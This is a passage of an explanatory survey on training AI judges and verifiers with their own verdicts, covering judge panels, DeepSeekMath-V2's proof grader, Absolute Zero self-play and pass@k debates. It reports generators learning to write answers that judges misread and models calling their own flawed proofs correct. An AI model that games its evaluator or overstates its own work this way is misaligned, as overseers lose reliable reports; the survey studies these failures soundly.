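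The measurements fit this account. Before training, a panel of three independent judges with the same individual rates would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers, and the real panel accepted 44%. After training, the figures were 47% and 55%. By then the main problem was that each judge accepted too many wrong answers on its own, and the correlation between judges added less. The proof assumes that judges respond only to plausibility, which isn't quite true, since Qwen3-14B still accepted right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones after training.

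Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before any comparison and accept the candidate only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate throughout. That is about one answer in a sample of 128, but a larger test on all 1,319 test questions gave a similar result. In that test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate, and the matching rule accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

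The judge's own ability now limits its errors. If its answer doesn't depend on the candidate, it can accept a wrong candidate only by arriving at the same wrong answer, and for that it has to be wrong itself. So

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on the problems where the candidate is wrong.

The judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The actual rate was lower because a judge that gets a problem wrong usually makes a different mistake than the generator did.

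A rate of 71.9% is far above 7%, so the judge that Zhou told to solve the problem can't have been comparing the candidate with an independent answer. From the excess, Δ = 0.719 − 0.07, Zhou calculates that the judge's answer and the candidate share at least 2Δ² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of mutual information. This assumes that the judge formed an answer and compared it with the candidate, as instructed. If it did, its answer depended heavily on the candidate.

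We can also use the method from the coin example to measure how much each verdict revealed about whether the answer was right. Each verdict carried 0.08 bits before training and less than 0.01 bits after. When the same model solved the problems itself, each verdict carried 0.62 of a possible 0.73 bits, even though the model was given no labels or reference answers. The model could therefore work out most of the useful information, but it hardly used this information when it judged the answers in front of it.

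Zhou concludes that the deciding factor is whether the judge commits to an answer first. But the judges probably also differed in how much computation they used. The plain judge had at most 256 tokens for its scores and explanation, while the solver in the Gemma experiment could reason for up to 2,048. Qwen3-4B was right 21% of the time as a generator without reasoning and 93% as a solver, and most of that difference must come from reasoning. The experiment is therefore an easy test of the remedy, because a judge that can reason is grading a generator that can't.

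If both roles reasoned equally well and always made the same mistakes, the judge would accept every wrong answer. The formula allows this, because the judge's accuracy on those problems would be zero. Zhou acknowledges that the remedy requires the two roles' errors to be largely independent and the judge to be able to do the task. On the programming problems, the judge picked from 16 programs. Committing first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

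When the solver's verdicts were used as the training reward, none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs passed. This prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

### Giving the judge the answer

A judge that can't solve a problem needs to get the answer from somewhere else. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. The 1.7B judge's failure fits this finding.

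Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested reference answers on open-ended requests, where no script can check for a match. Eleven open models picked the better answer in pairs that people had already compared. The reference was either the judge's own answer or one from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people, on average.

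| Prompt | Reference | All five test sets | Pairs designed to mislead judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | none | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Older | the judge's own | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Older | GPT-4o's | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| New | none | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| New | GPT-4o's | 79.1% | 74.9% |

With the older prompt, judges improved as much on the misleading pairs by writing their own answer first as by reading GPT-4o's. Writing an answer first looks like a mild version of Zhou's remedy, and it needs no outside information. With the new prompt, which explains in detail how to use the reference, GPT-4o's answers added 5.4 points overall. Some of that gain probably comes from information the weaker judges lacked, but we can't tell how much because the comparison doesn't include the new prompt with the judge's own answer as the reference.

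References have limits too. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that a judge working only from references marks down correct answers that the references leave out. Judges also don't always follow the references they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by them. Grading became much less reliable because the judges relied on their own knowledge instead, and common prompt changes didn't fix this. Ignoring a false reference may be sensible, but a judge with the same habit would also resist a correct reference when it most needs one, to correct its own mistake.

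### The driver and the fuel gauge

Philosophers call a similar problem bootstrapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes the standard case, which Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, although she has never checked whether it is accurate. The gauge happens to be reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After many days, she notes that the gauge has been right every time and concludes that it is reliable.

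Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reading the gauge, trusting it, and generalising from many cases are all reliable processes here, so Roxanne's conclusion seems justified under reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is more general, because any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable makes it too easy to know that it is reliable.

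The natural repair is to require that we know a source is reliable before we rely on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that we would then need a second source to confirm the first one's reliability, a third to confirm the second's, and so on until we ran out of sources or reasoned in a circle. We can't show that our senses are reliable without using them at some point. James Van Cleve therefore argues that a theory that rules out easy knowledge altogether leads to scepticism.

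Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects that Roxanne's reasoning is a "no-lose investigation". She knows in advance that she will find a match whatever the gauge reads, so her procedure could never count against the gauge. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and by inventing convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so he can't learn the answer from them.

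Jonathan Weisberg blames feedback. Roxanne infers that the gauge is accurate from her beliefs about the tank, but she got those beliefs from the readings, and they can't support the conclusion more strongly than the readings do. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, derives this from the usual rule for updating probabilities on all of one's evidence. At the end of the week, Roxanne's confidence should be

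P(the gauge is reliable | all the readings),

and her beliefs about the tank don't appear in it. This is close to the data processing inequality, since turning readings into beliefs about the tank adds no information about the gauge. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) replies that Weisberg's ban on all reasoning of this kind is too broad, and that more modest restrictions would be enough to stop Roxanne.

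Suppose Roxanne starts 50% confident that the gauge works, and that a broken gauge shows one of five levels at random. If a working gauge would also show each level equally often, a hundred readings leave her at 50%. Checking the gauge against a dipstick does help, because a broken gauge would match it only one time in five. One match raises her confidence to 83%, and a second raises it to 96%.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, holds that Roxanne's mistake comes earlier, when she trusts an unchecked gauge about anything, including the fuel. Using the gauge to check itself is just one example of this mistake. This view avoids the awkward result that she may believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the two agree. However, it also brings back the threat of scepticism about our senses.

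### What carries over to a self-trained judge

Training raises Zhou's pass rate whether or not the answers improve, so a rise from 72% to 94% is no evidence of better answers. Once a script has stored the verdicts as training labels, they look like new data, but they came from the same weights. Barnett's complaint also applies, since the untrained judge already passed more wrong answers than right ones.

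The model is worse off than Roxanne in one respect, because the generator learns to write the kind of answer that the judge misreads, whereas her tank doesn't respond to the gauge.

In other respects it is better, because a model can work a problem out separately and may then contradict its own verdict, while a gauge has only one way of arriving at a reading. In Zhou's experiment the judge passed 94% of the answers, but its own solutions would have matched only about 20% of them. A developer could have noticed this mismatch without an answer key. Titelbaum also has to stipulate that Roxanne's brother drives or partly refills the car each day, so that the pattern of readings can't show that the gauge is unreliable. Otherwise a reading of "full" after a week of driving would be evidence against the gauge, much as two contradictory verdicts are evidence against a judge in ICM.

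Neither check helps if the model has learned a false fact and repeats it consistently. Its separate answer will match the wrong candidate, and its verdicts won't contradict one another. Finding that kind of error requires an external measure, such as Zhou's hidden answer key or the 100 human-checked prompts that RecurSE's developers used to decide when to stop.

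## A proof grader that takes over its own labelling

A judge can commit to its own answer first only if there is an answer to compare. A mathematical proof has no such answer, so the judge has to follow the argument and decide whether every step holds. A majority vote on final answers can't label proofs either, because a correct conclusion may rest on a bad argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a judge of written proofs, first on experts' scores and then on labels that the judge helped to produce. (This is a different Shao from the one who tested random rewards.)

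### Scores, and reasons for the scores

The grader gives each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap. For training, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. The grader lists the faults it finds in a proof and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the grader's reward is

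1 − |s′ − s|.

A grader can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the fault. The experts therefore also marked the grader's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to predict those marks. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Its mark multiplies the first grader's reward, so a right score backed only by invented faults earns nothing. The researchers trained the final grader on both kinds of expert marks, and it can both score proofs and check analyses.

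On held-out proofs, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. This is the only figure Shao and colleagues give for how the grading changed, and it has two weaknesses. The meta-verifier rated the analyses, and the grader had been trained to raise those ratings. The meta-verifier is also instructed to approve any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. The improvement therefore means the grader raised fewer false alarms, not that it missed fewer errors.

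### Paying the generator to be honest

The generator starts from the grader's weights and trains on the grader's scores. When it had to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. The researchers changed its reward to

0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-analysis).

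A worthless proof now earns 0 if the generator labels it correct and 0.24 if the generator identifies its real faults. A correct proof that the generator labels correct earns 1.

But the grader's score determines what counts as honest. If the grader misses a fault in a proof and gives the proof a score of 1, a generator that reports the fault and scores itself 0 earns a reward of 0.76, while one that claims success earns 1.

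### Labels without people

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and scoring the new proofs took experts longer. At first the researchers gave the experts several of the grader's analyses of each proof as a guide. Later they replaced the experts with a procedure:

1. The grader writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis is valid if most of them confirm it.
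3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The paper doesn't give values for n, m and k. In the last two training iterations, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't say how often the two agreed.

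The procedure works because a fault is easier to confirm than to find. Suppose a proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries a few values will probably believe it. But once somebody points to n = 40, the reader can confirm the fault with one line of arithmetic, 1,600 + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41².

Repetition helps with the finding. If a grader finds a certain fault 30% of the time, the chance that it finds it at least once in eight independent tries is

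1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%.

A majority vote among the same eight gradings would reject the proof only 6% of the time, because most of them list no fault. DeepSeek's rule can overturn the majority's verdict if a minority of the gradings list a fault and checking confirms it.

### Missed faults and false alarms

To see how the whole rule behaves, suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Each check is right 80% of the time, so the majority of five checks is right 94% of the time. On a correct proof, the grader reports an imaginary fault in 10% of its gradings. The last row of the table uses a weaker check, which confirms an imaginary fault 60% of the time. For simplicity, every report of a fault gives the same score, and the grader imagines no extra faults in flawed proofs.

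| Proof | Labelled correct | Set aside | Labelled flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fault the grader finds 30% of the time | 7% | 22% | 71% |
| Has a fault the grader never finds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct, good check | 95% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Correct, weak check | 57% | 33% | 10% |

With the weak check, voting makes errors more likely, as it did for Condorcet's voters who were each right only 40% of the time. Raising k would protect more correct proofs but would also leave more real faults unlabelled.

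Grading the proofs in the second row more times doesn't help. They enter the training set labelled as correct, which can do lasting harm. If a later version of the grader detects the fault in one of these proofs and gives it 0, its reward is 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, while a version that still misses the fault gets the full reward. The grader could learn to recognise that kind of fault from other proofs, but training on these labels would work against that.

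The number of faults that belong in the second row depends on whether the grader misses flawed proofs randomly or systematically. If it catches the same 30% of flawed proofs every time, eight gradings still catch only 30%.

Measurements suggest that real graders are somewhere in between. *AdvancedMathBench* trained a grader on about 2,000 expert annotations, plus some repaired proofs, and then required eight gradings to agree before accepting a proof. On 94 held-out proofs, this requirement raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81% to 79%. If the gradings had been independent and all the proofs equally hard, those shares would have changed to nearly 100% and 19%. Repeated gradings by one model mostly give the same verdict, so they rarely reveal anything that the first one missed.

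### What DeepSeek's results show

For the hardest problems, the final generator wrote 64 proofs and graded each of them 64 times. It then revised the best ones to fix the reported faults, stopping when a proof passed all 64 gradings or after 16 rounds. According to DeepSeek's experts, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is gold-medal level. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with 73.8% of the points. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The last two competitions were about a year old when the paper came out, so the model may have seen some of the solutions.

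Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 gradings, and for the other problems the generator typically identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the final grader was useful, though the competitions have only 24 problems in total. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 in-house problems, but this comparison is less convincing because DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs. The generator had been trained to score well with that grader, which can raise the pass rate without improving accuracy.

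Shao and colleagues don't compare the grader's accuracy before and after the two iterations that used no human labels. The system as a whole clearly worked, but its results don't show how much the grader learned from labels it helped make.

### Where the information came from

The outside signal came from experts, who scored proofs and analyses of proofs. A score with three levels carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and the paper doesn't report how many scores the experts gave. People also wrote the rubrics and chose n, m and k. The later labels came from the model and its random sampling, so by the data processing inequality they could not add information about the world.

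They could add computation, which matters here because a proof's validity follows from its text and the rules of logic. The procedure has the same role as AlphaZero's search. It is slower and more reliable than a single verdict, and the model is then trained to match its results in a single verdict. When a proof is labelled 0, gradings that find the real fault get the full reward, and gradings that find no fault and award a 1 get none. Training makes the first kind more likely, so a fault that once took eight tries to find may later take one.

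In AlphaZero, however, the rules of the game determine who won. Here the label 1 only means that the grader found no fault that survived checking. He et al. list DeepSeekMath-V2's self-verification among external rewards, alongside compilers and proof assistants. They argue that such rewards are independent of the model's internal state and don't get less reliable as the model improves. That is true of a compiler, but DeepSeek's grader is a trained model. From the second iteration, it started from weights that had also been trained to write proofs, so the grader and the generator could easily share a misunderstanding.

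### Later systems

The closest successor is NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 IMO, which Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They trained one version of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model by imitation on 414,890 examples, more than half of them gradings of proofs. They trained another by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's reward design, but left out the part that rewards honest self-assessment. In the competition, the system accepted a proof only if both versions gave it full marks in all eight of their gradings.

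They tested this rule and others on 300 proofs, most of them difficult cases, with a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic providing the reference verdicts:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation version, 8 of 8 gradings | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Both versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
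| Both versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The second version rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the first had accepted, so a differently trained grader caught errors that eight gradings by one model had missed. Requiring all 16 gradings to agree also rejected four in five correct proofs, because one objection was enough to reject a proof and nothing checked whether the objection was justified. This does little harm during a search, since rejected proofs can still be revised. It would do far more harm if the gradings were used as training labels, which is why DeepSeek has a second grader.

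One wrong proof relied on a false symmetry argument and reached a conclusion that an explicit counterexample refutes. It received full marks in all 16 gradings and in eight more from the original Nemotron model, so no way of combining those 24 verdicts could have exposed it.

At the IMO, the system scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own graders had estimated about 32 points, and the jury gave a similar estimate when it graded the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on the two unsolved problems, so judges from four companies made the same mistake. According to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect score by an AI model that year.

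Models have improved less at grading proofs than at writing them. *AdvancedMathBench* tested leading mid-2026 models on 888 university-level proofs, chosen because they were hard to judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 78% of the valid proofs and rejected 71% of the invalid ones. When it also had to give sound reasons, it succeeded on only 56% of the invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models agreed with experts on 48 olympiad proofs with planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, while no model exceeded 0.53 without a reference solution. Taking the most common of 16 grades helped only slightly, though the researchers had set the models to vary their answers very little.

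Results on checking the grader's reasons are mixed. In *AdvancedMathBench*, rewarding the grader for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67% to 72%, but the model that checked the reasons could read an expert's analysis. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* tried a reward like DeepSeek's, with GPT-5.2 in place of the meta-verifier, and found that it had little effect on how many problems the generator solved with the judge's feedback.

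Its own method also trains a slow procedure into a fast judge, but gets its advantage from a reference solution. Qwen3-8B was given the solution and looked for faults in an answer, and the same model then learned to give that feedback without the solution. After 20 rounds of revision on hard mathematics problems, the generator solved 27.4% with the trained judge's feedback and 20.6% with the untrained judge's. The gain came from having the uninformed judge write its own feedback and training that towards what the informed judge would have written, since copying the informed judge's feedback didn't help.

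Other groups have kept an outside check on the labels. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains on machine-made labels that people have audited. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each proof in both ordinary language and Lean, a formal language whose proof checker then labelled every step. Training on these labels raised a small model's accuracy on individual steps from 48.2% to 74.7%.

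## Running the code: an interpreter as the source of verdicts

A training script can check a computer program by running it in an interpreter and reading the result, without needing a judge's opinion. The interpreter has no weights to train, so it can't become more lenient as RecurSE's auditor did, and how neat the code looks doesn't affect the result.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop in which one language model invents programming exercises and solves them, and a Python interpreter supplies the correct answers. The only exercise people provide is a trivial program that returns its own input.

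### How Absolute Zero makes its own exercises

Each exercise has three parts: a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. Hiding one part turns this into a question:

- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [6] would also count.
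- Induction: given some inputs, their outputs and a short description, write the program.

A round of training goes as follows:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few earlier exercises and writes a new program with an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. The interpreter runs the program twice. The script keeps the exercise if the program returns the same value both times, raises no error and uses no forbidden packages. The returned value becomes the ground truth.
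3. As solver, the same model attempts the exercises, and the interpreter checks its answers. For induction, it also tests the solver's program on pairs that the solver has not seen.
4. Training rewards both roles and updates the shared weights.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

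0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

The formula gives the highest reward to exercises that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring exercises of moderate difficulty.

The table gives average scores before and after training for four models, all small and old by the standards of late 2026.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
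| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7B coder model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size that had trained in a similar way on human-made problems.

The Qwen models practised only on code but gained two to six times as much in mathematics as in coding. Coding skills may transfer to mathematics, but the starting scores are suspiciously low. The 14B model began below the 7B model in mathematics, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model already scored 37.0. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from learning to give answers in the expected form. Random rewards had been enough to improve a related Qwen model, but the ablations, which remove one part of the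 method at a time, don't include a run with them.

In one ablation with a general-purpose 7B model, training only the solver raised the overall average from 39.8 to 45.4, while the full method raised it to 46.8. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on exercises with correct answers rather than from learning to invent better exercises.

### Why such loops level off

Self-play loops of this kind often improve quickly and then stall or get worse. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the loop keeps producing new exercises after they stop containing anything the model can still learn. (This is not the Liu who led the work on RecurSE.) For instance, the proposer may drift towards trivial programs or towards exercises that are impossible at the solver's level.

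They measure learnable information as epiplexity, or reusable structure. To estimate it, they train a solver on a set of exercises and apply a version of Finzi and colleagues' loss-curve method. Because the solver could train until it had memorised everything, they take the estimate from the point where its description of the data is shortest.

In the first of two small experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on exercises from three proposers. Stronger proposers wrote exercises with more learnable information, and induction exercises contained much more than the other two kinds. The measured amount rose and then fell as the solvers got larger. Liu and colleagues think the largest solvers memorised the exercises instead of learning their structure. But all these models were already pretrained, so a large one may have had less left to learn.

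The second experiment ran Absolute Zero's method on a 3B model. Learnable information went up and down sharply instead of rising, the solver got worse and the exercises became repetitive. This fits their diagnosis, but Zhao and colleagues had also seen their 3B model level off while the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps. A failure at 3B may therefore be weak evidence about larger models.

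Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting improvement:

- Proposing and checking must stay easier than solving, and whatever the solver learns must flow back to the proposer and the judge. They call this asymmetric co-evolution.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more weights or longer reasoning, so that it can absorb more complex material.
- The system must look for outside material, such as documents, that suits what the solver can't yet do.

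Liu and colleagues did not train a model that meets these conditions, so their proposal is untested. Of these, only the search for outside material could add information about the world. Better-matched exercises and a larger model would help the system extract more from what it already has. They also warn that learnable information can't replace accuracy as a measure, because some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

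### What a run tells a judge

The interpreter is an outside signal, yet the output of a run follows from the program, the input and the rules of Python. For a reasoner with unlimited time who knows those rules,

H(output | program, input) = 0,

and running the program would reveal nothing. In this respect the interpreter resembles the search in AlphaZero, which also supplied computation and no new facts.

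A judge with limited time does learn something. If it is 50% sure that a program passes its tests, running them removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If it is 90% sure, a pass tells it only 0.15 bits and a failure 3.32 bits, so the average is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits.

At 99%, the average falls to 0.08 bits, so running code adds little information for a judge that is nearly always confident and correct.

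These averages assume that the judge's confidence is justified. Suppose it is 90% sure of programs that pass only 60% of the time. The average surprise is then 1.42 bits, more than the 1 bit of information a yes-or-no result can carry. Of this, 0.97 bits is information from the result, and the other 0.45 measures how far off the judge's confidence was. Training on such results can correct the overconfidence, while a loop that trusts the judge's own verdicts would leave it in place.

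A model may also be wrong about the rules of the language. In Python, round(2.5) returns 2 because halves are rounded to the nearest even number. A model that had learned that the answer is 3 might not find the mistake however long it reasoned, but running the code once would reveal it. In this case the interpreter adds new information, though only about Python.

Absolute Zero's instructions forbid programs that use random numbers, dates, files or network requests. These restrictions keep the answers reproducible, but they also exclude programs that read a website or a sensor, which could bring in facts about anything. As a result, the loop can learn only about computation.

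### What a program does and what somebody wanted

An interpreter shows what a program does, but not whether the user wanted that. For example, if a user asks for the median of a list, the model might write a program that sorts the numbers and returns the one just above the middle, then write a test that expects 3 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. The program passes the test, even though the user wanted 2.5. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because its exercises have no user.

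More tests written by the same model may not help. Suppose the model understands 80% of requests correctly, and 70% of its programs do what it intended, whether or not it understood the request. Before any test, 56% of the programs are what the user wanted. If the tests catch every program that doesn't do what the model intended, 80% of the programs that pass are what the user wanted. A thousand more tests would not raise that figure, because when the model misunderstands a request, its tests and its program share the misunderstanding. The test results provide 0.48 of the 0.99 bits needed to determine whether a program is what the user wanted.

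People who write tests add outside information about what they want a program to do, but often not enough. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair its programs using the example tests printed with competition problems. With a real interpreter running those tests, 86.1% of the final programs passed them on one set of problems, but only 65.3% passed the larger set of hidden tests. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) note that automatically generated tests often miss cases, and that for open-ended tasks it is hard to state what the test should check. For their experiments, they kept only problems whose tests had accepted more than 90% of the correct programs users had submitted and rejected more than 90% of the incorrect ones.

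Proof checkers have the same limit. Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed rules, so an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the intended one. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem. A careless translation of a claim about ordinary subtraction can therefore be true when the original is false, or the reverse. If the assumptions of a formal statement contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them. A person or another model has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, though this is usually much quicker than checking the proof.

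### Judging a program without running it

Running code is sometimes slow, expensive or impossible, for instance when a program needs software that isn't installed. If a model learned from past runs to predict the results of new ones, its weights would perform the computation that the interpreter performed before.

Maimon and colleagues at Meta recorded the line-by-line execution of about 30 million Python functions. Another model turned the records into plain-language explanations, and the researchers discarded those that ended in the wrong output. They trained models on the remaining explanations, then used reinforcement learning to train them to predict what competition programs print. On CruxEval, a test of predicting the output of short functions, a 7B model trained on ordinary reasoning examples scored 48.5%. Adding the explanations to its training data raised the score to 75.5%, before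 any reinforcement learning. For a 3B model, the score rose from 37.5% to 68.0%.

The skill also helped with choosing among programs. The model wrote several solutions to a problem, predicted what each would print on the example tests, and submitted the one it expected to pass the most. Its solve rate was 2 to 8 points higher than with ordinary solving, although the paper's summary gives the gain as up to 5.5 points. The example tests were already in the prompt when the model wrote the programs, so the gain at this stage came from computation rather than new information.

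Repair worked almost as well with predictions as with real runs. CWM, a larger Meta model, solved 63.2% of one set of problems when it repaired its programs using its own predictions, 65.3% when it used an interpreter, and 60.8% after training only to solve problems. The procedure depends on training in prediction, because two models that weren't trained to predict what their programs would do scored lower when they used it. One of them, Qwen3-32B, fell by 20.1 points on one set. Maimon and colleagues observed that these models made wrong predictions and ignored feedback.

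This judge was also tested on another model's work, unlike most of the self-trained judges so far. A version of CWM trained only to predict outputs was right 86.1% of the time on programs by Qwen3-32B. It is still weak at runs with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and the experiments cover only single-file competition programs.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained judges more directly. Each item was a programming problem with two to five solutions, exactly one of which had passed every test. The judge earned a reward for picking that one without running any code. After training on 50,000 of these items, the best 14B judge averaged 80.5% accuracy across four test sets, compared with 32.1% for guessing. It scored 83.7% on programs written by stronger models than those in its training data, but only 66.8% when the wrong programs passed at least 70% of the tests. The comparison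 with guessing doesn't show how good the model was before this training.

Comparisons between their trained judges are more informative. A 14B judge that could reason only briefly averaged 62.7%, so the best judge owed much of its accuracy to computation at the time of judging. Judges that learned only from their correct verdicts, and not from their mistakes, scored about 12.6 points lower at every size. Training on a fixed set of evaluations instead of fresh ones lowered accuracy by 6.7 points at 14B and 23.3 at 1.5B, though the smallest judge often failed to give a readable verdict. These results support the use of fresh evaluations, which RecurSE's developers had argued for without isolating the effect.

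*SWE-RM* (2025) points to using such judges alongside tests. Tests usually return a pass or a fail, while a trained judge can give a graded score. Earlier software engineering systems worked better when they combined the two.

### Whether true rewards only sharpen

Even correct verdicts might do no more than bring out what a model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued this after letting models try each problem many times. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

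1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The average over all problems is called pass@k. Models trained with answer keys or program tests beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem. But in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. A model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions, however, stayed ahead of its base model throughout. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes it easier to find solutions the base model can already produce, while learning from a stronger model can add new ones.

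A small example shows how a model can get better and worse at once:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the pattern to success rates moving towards 0% or 100%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that training may settle on a wrong approach before a rare correct solution turns up. With eight attempts per round, a solution that appears in 1% of attempts turns up in only about 8% of rounds.

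Critics replied that pass@k was the wrong measure, or that the models had not trained for long enough. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, checked whether the curves really cross. Of nine public models tested under common limits on answer length, only one showed both an early gain and a later loss beyond sampling error, and only narrowly. The limits also distort the comparison, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers, and its trained version did so in 12.2%.

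With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two 1.5B models gained 7.6 and 11.4 points at one attempt but lost about 2 points at 128 attempts. Two 7B models showed no clear loss, but small losses are hard to detect. Yang calculates that a test with 1,000 problems would have detected the loss in one of the earlier comparisons only about a fifth of the time.

The losses were also concentrated in 2–3% of problems, where the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. Other problems of the same initial difficulty became easier. The base model solved two competition problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

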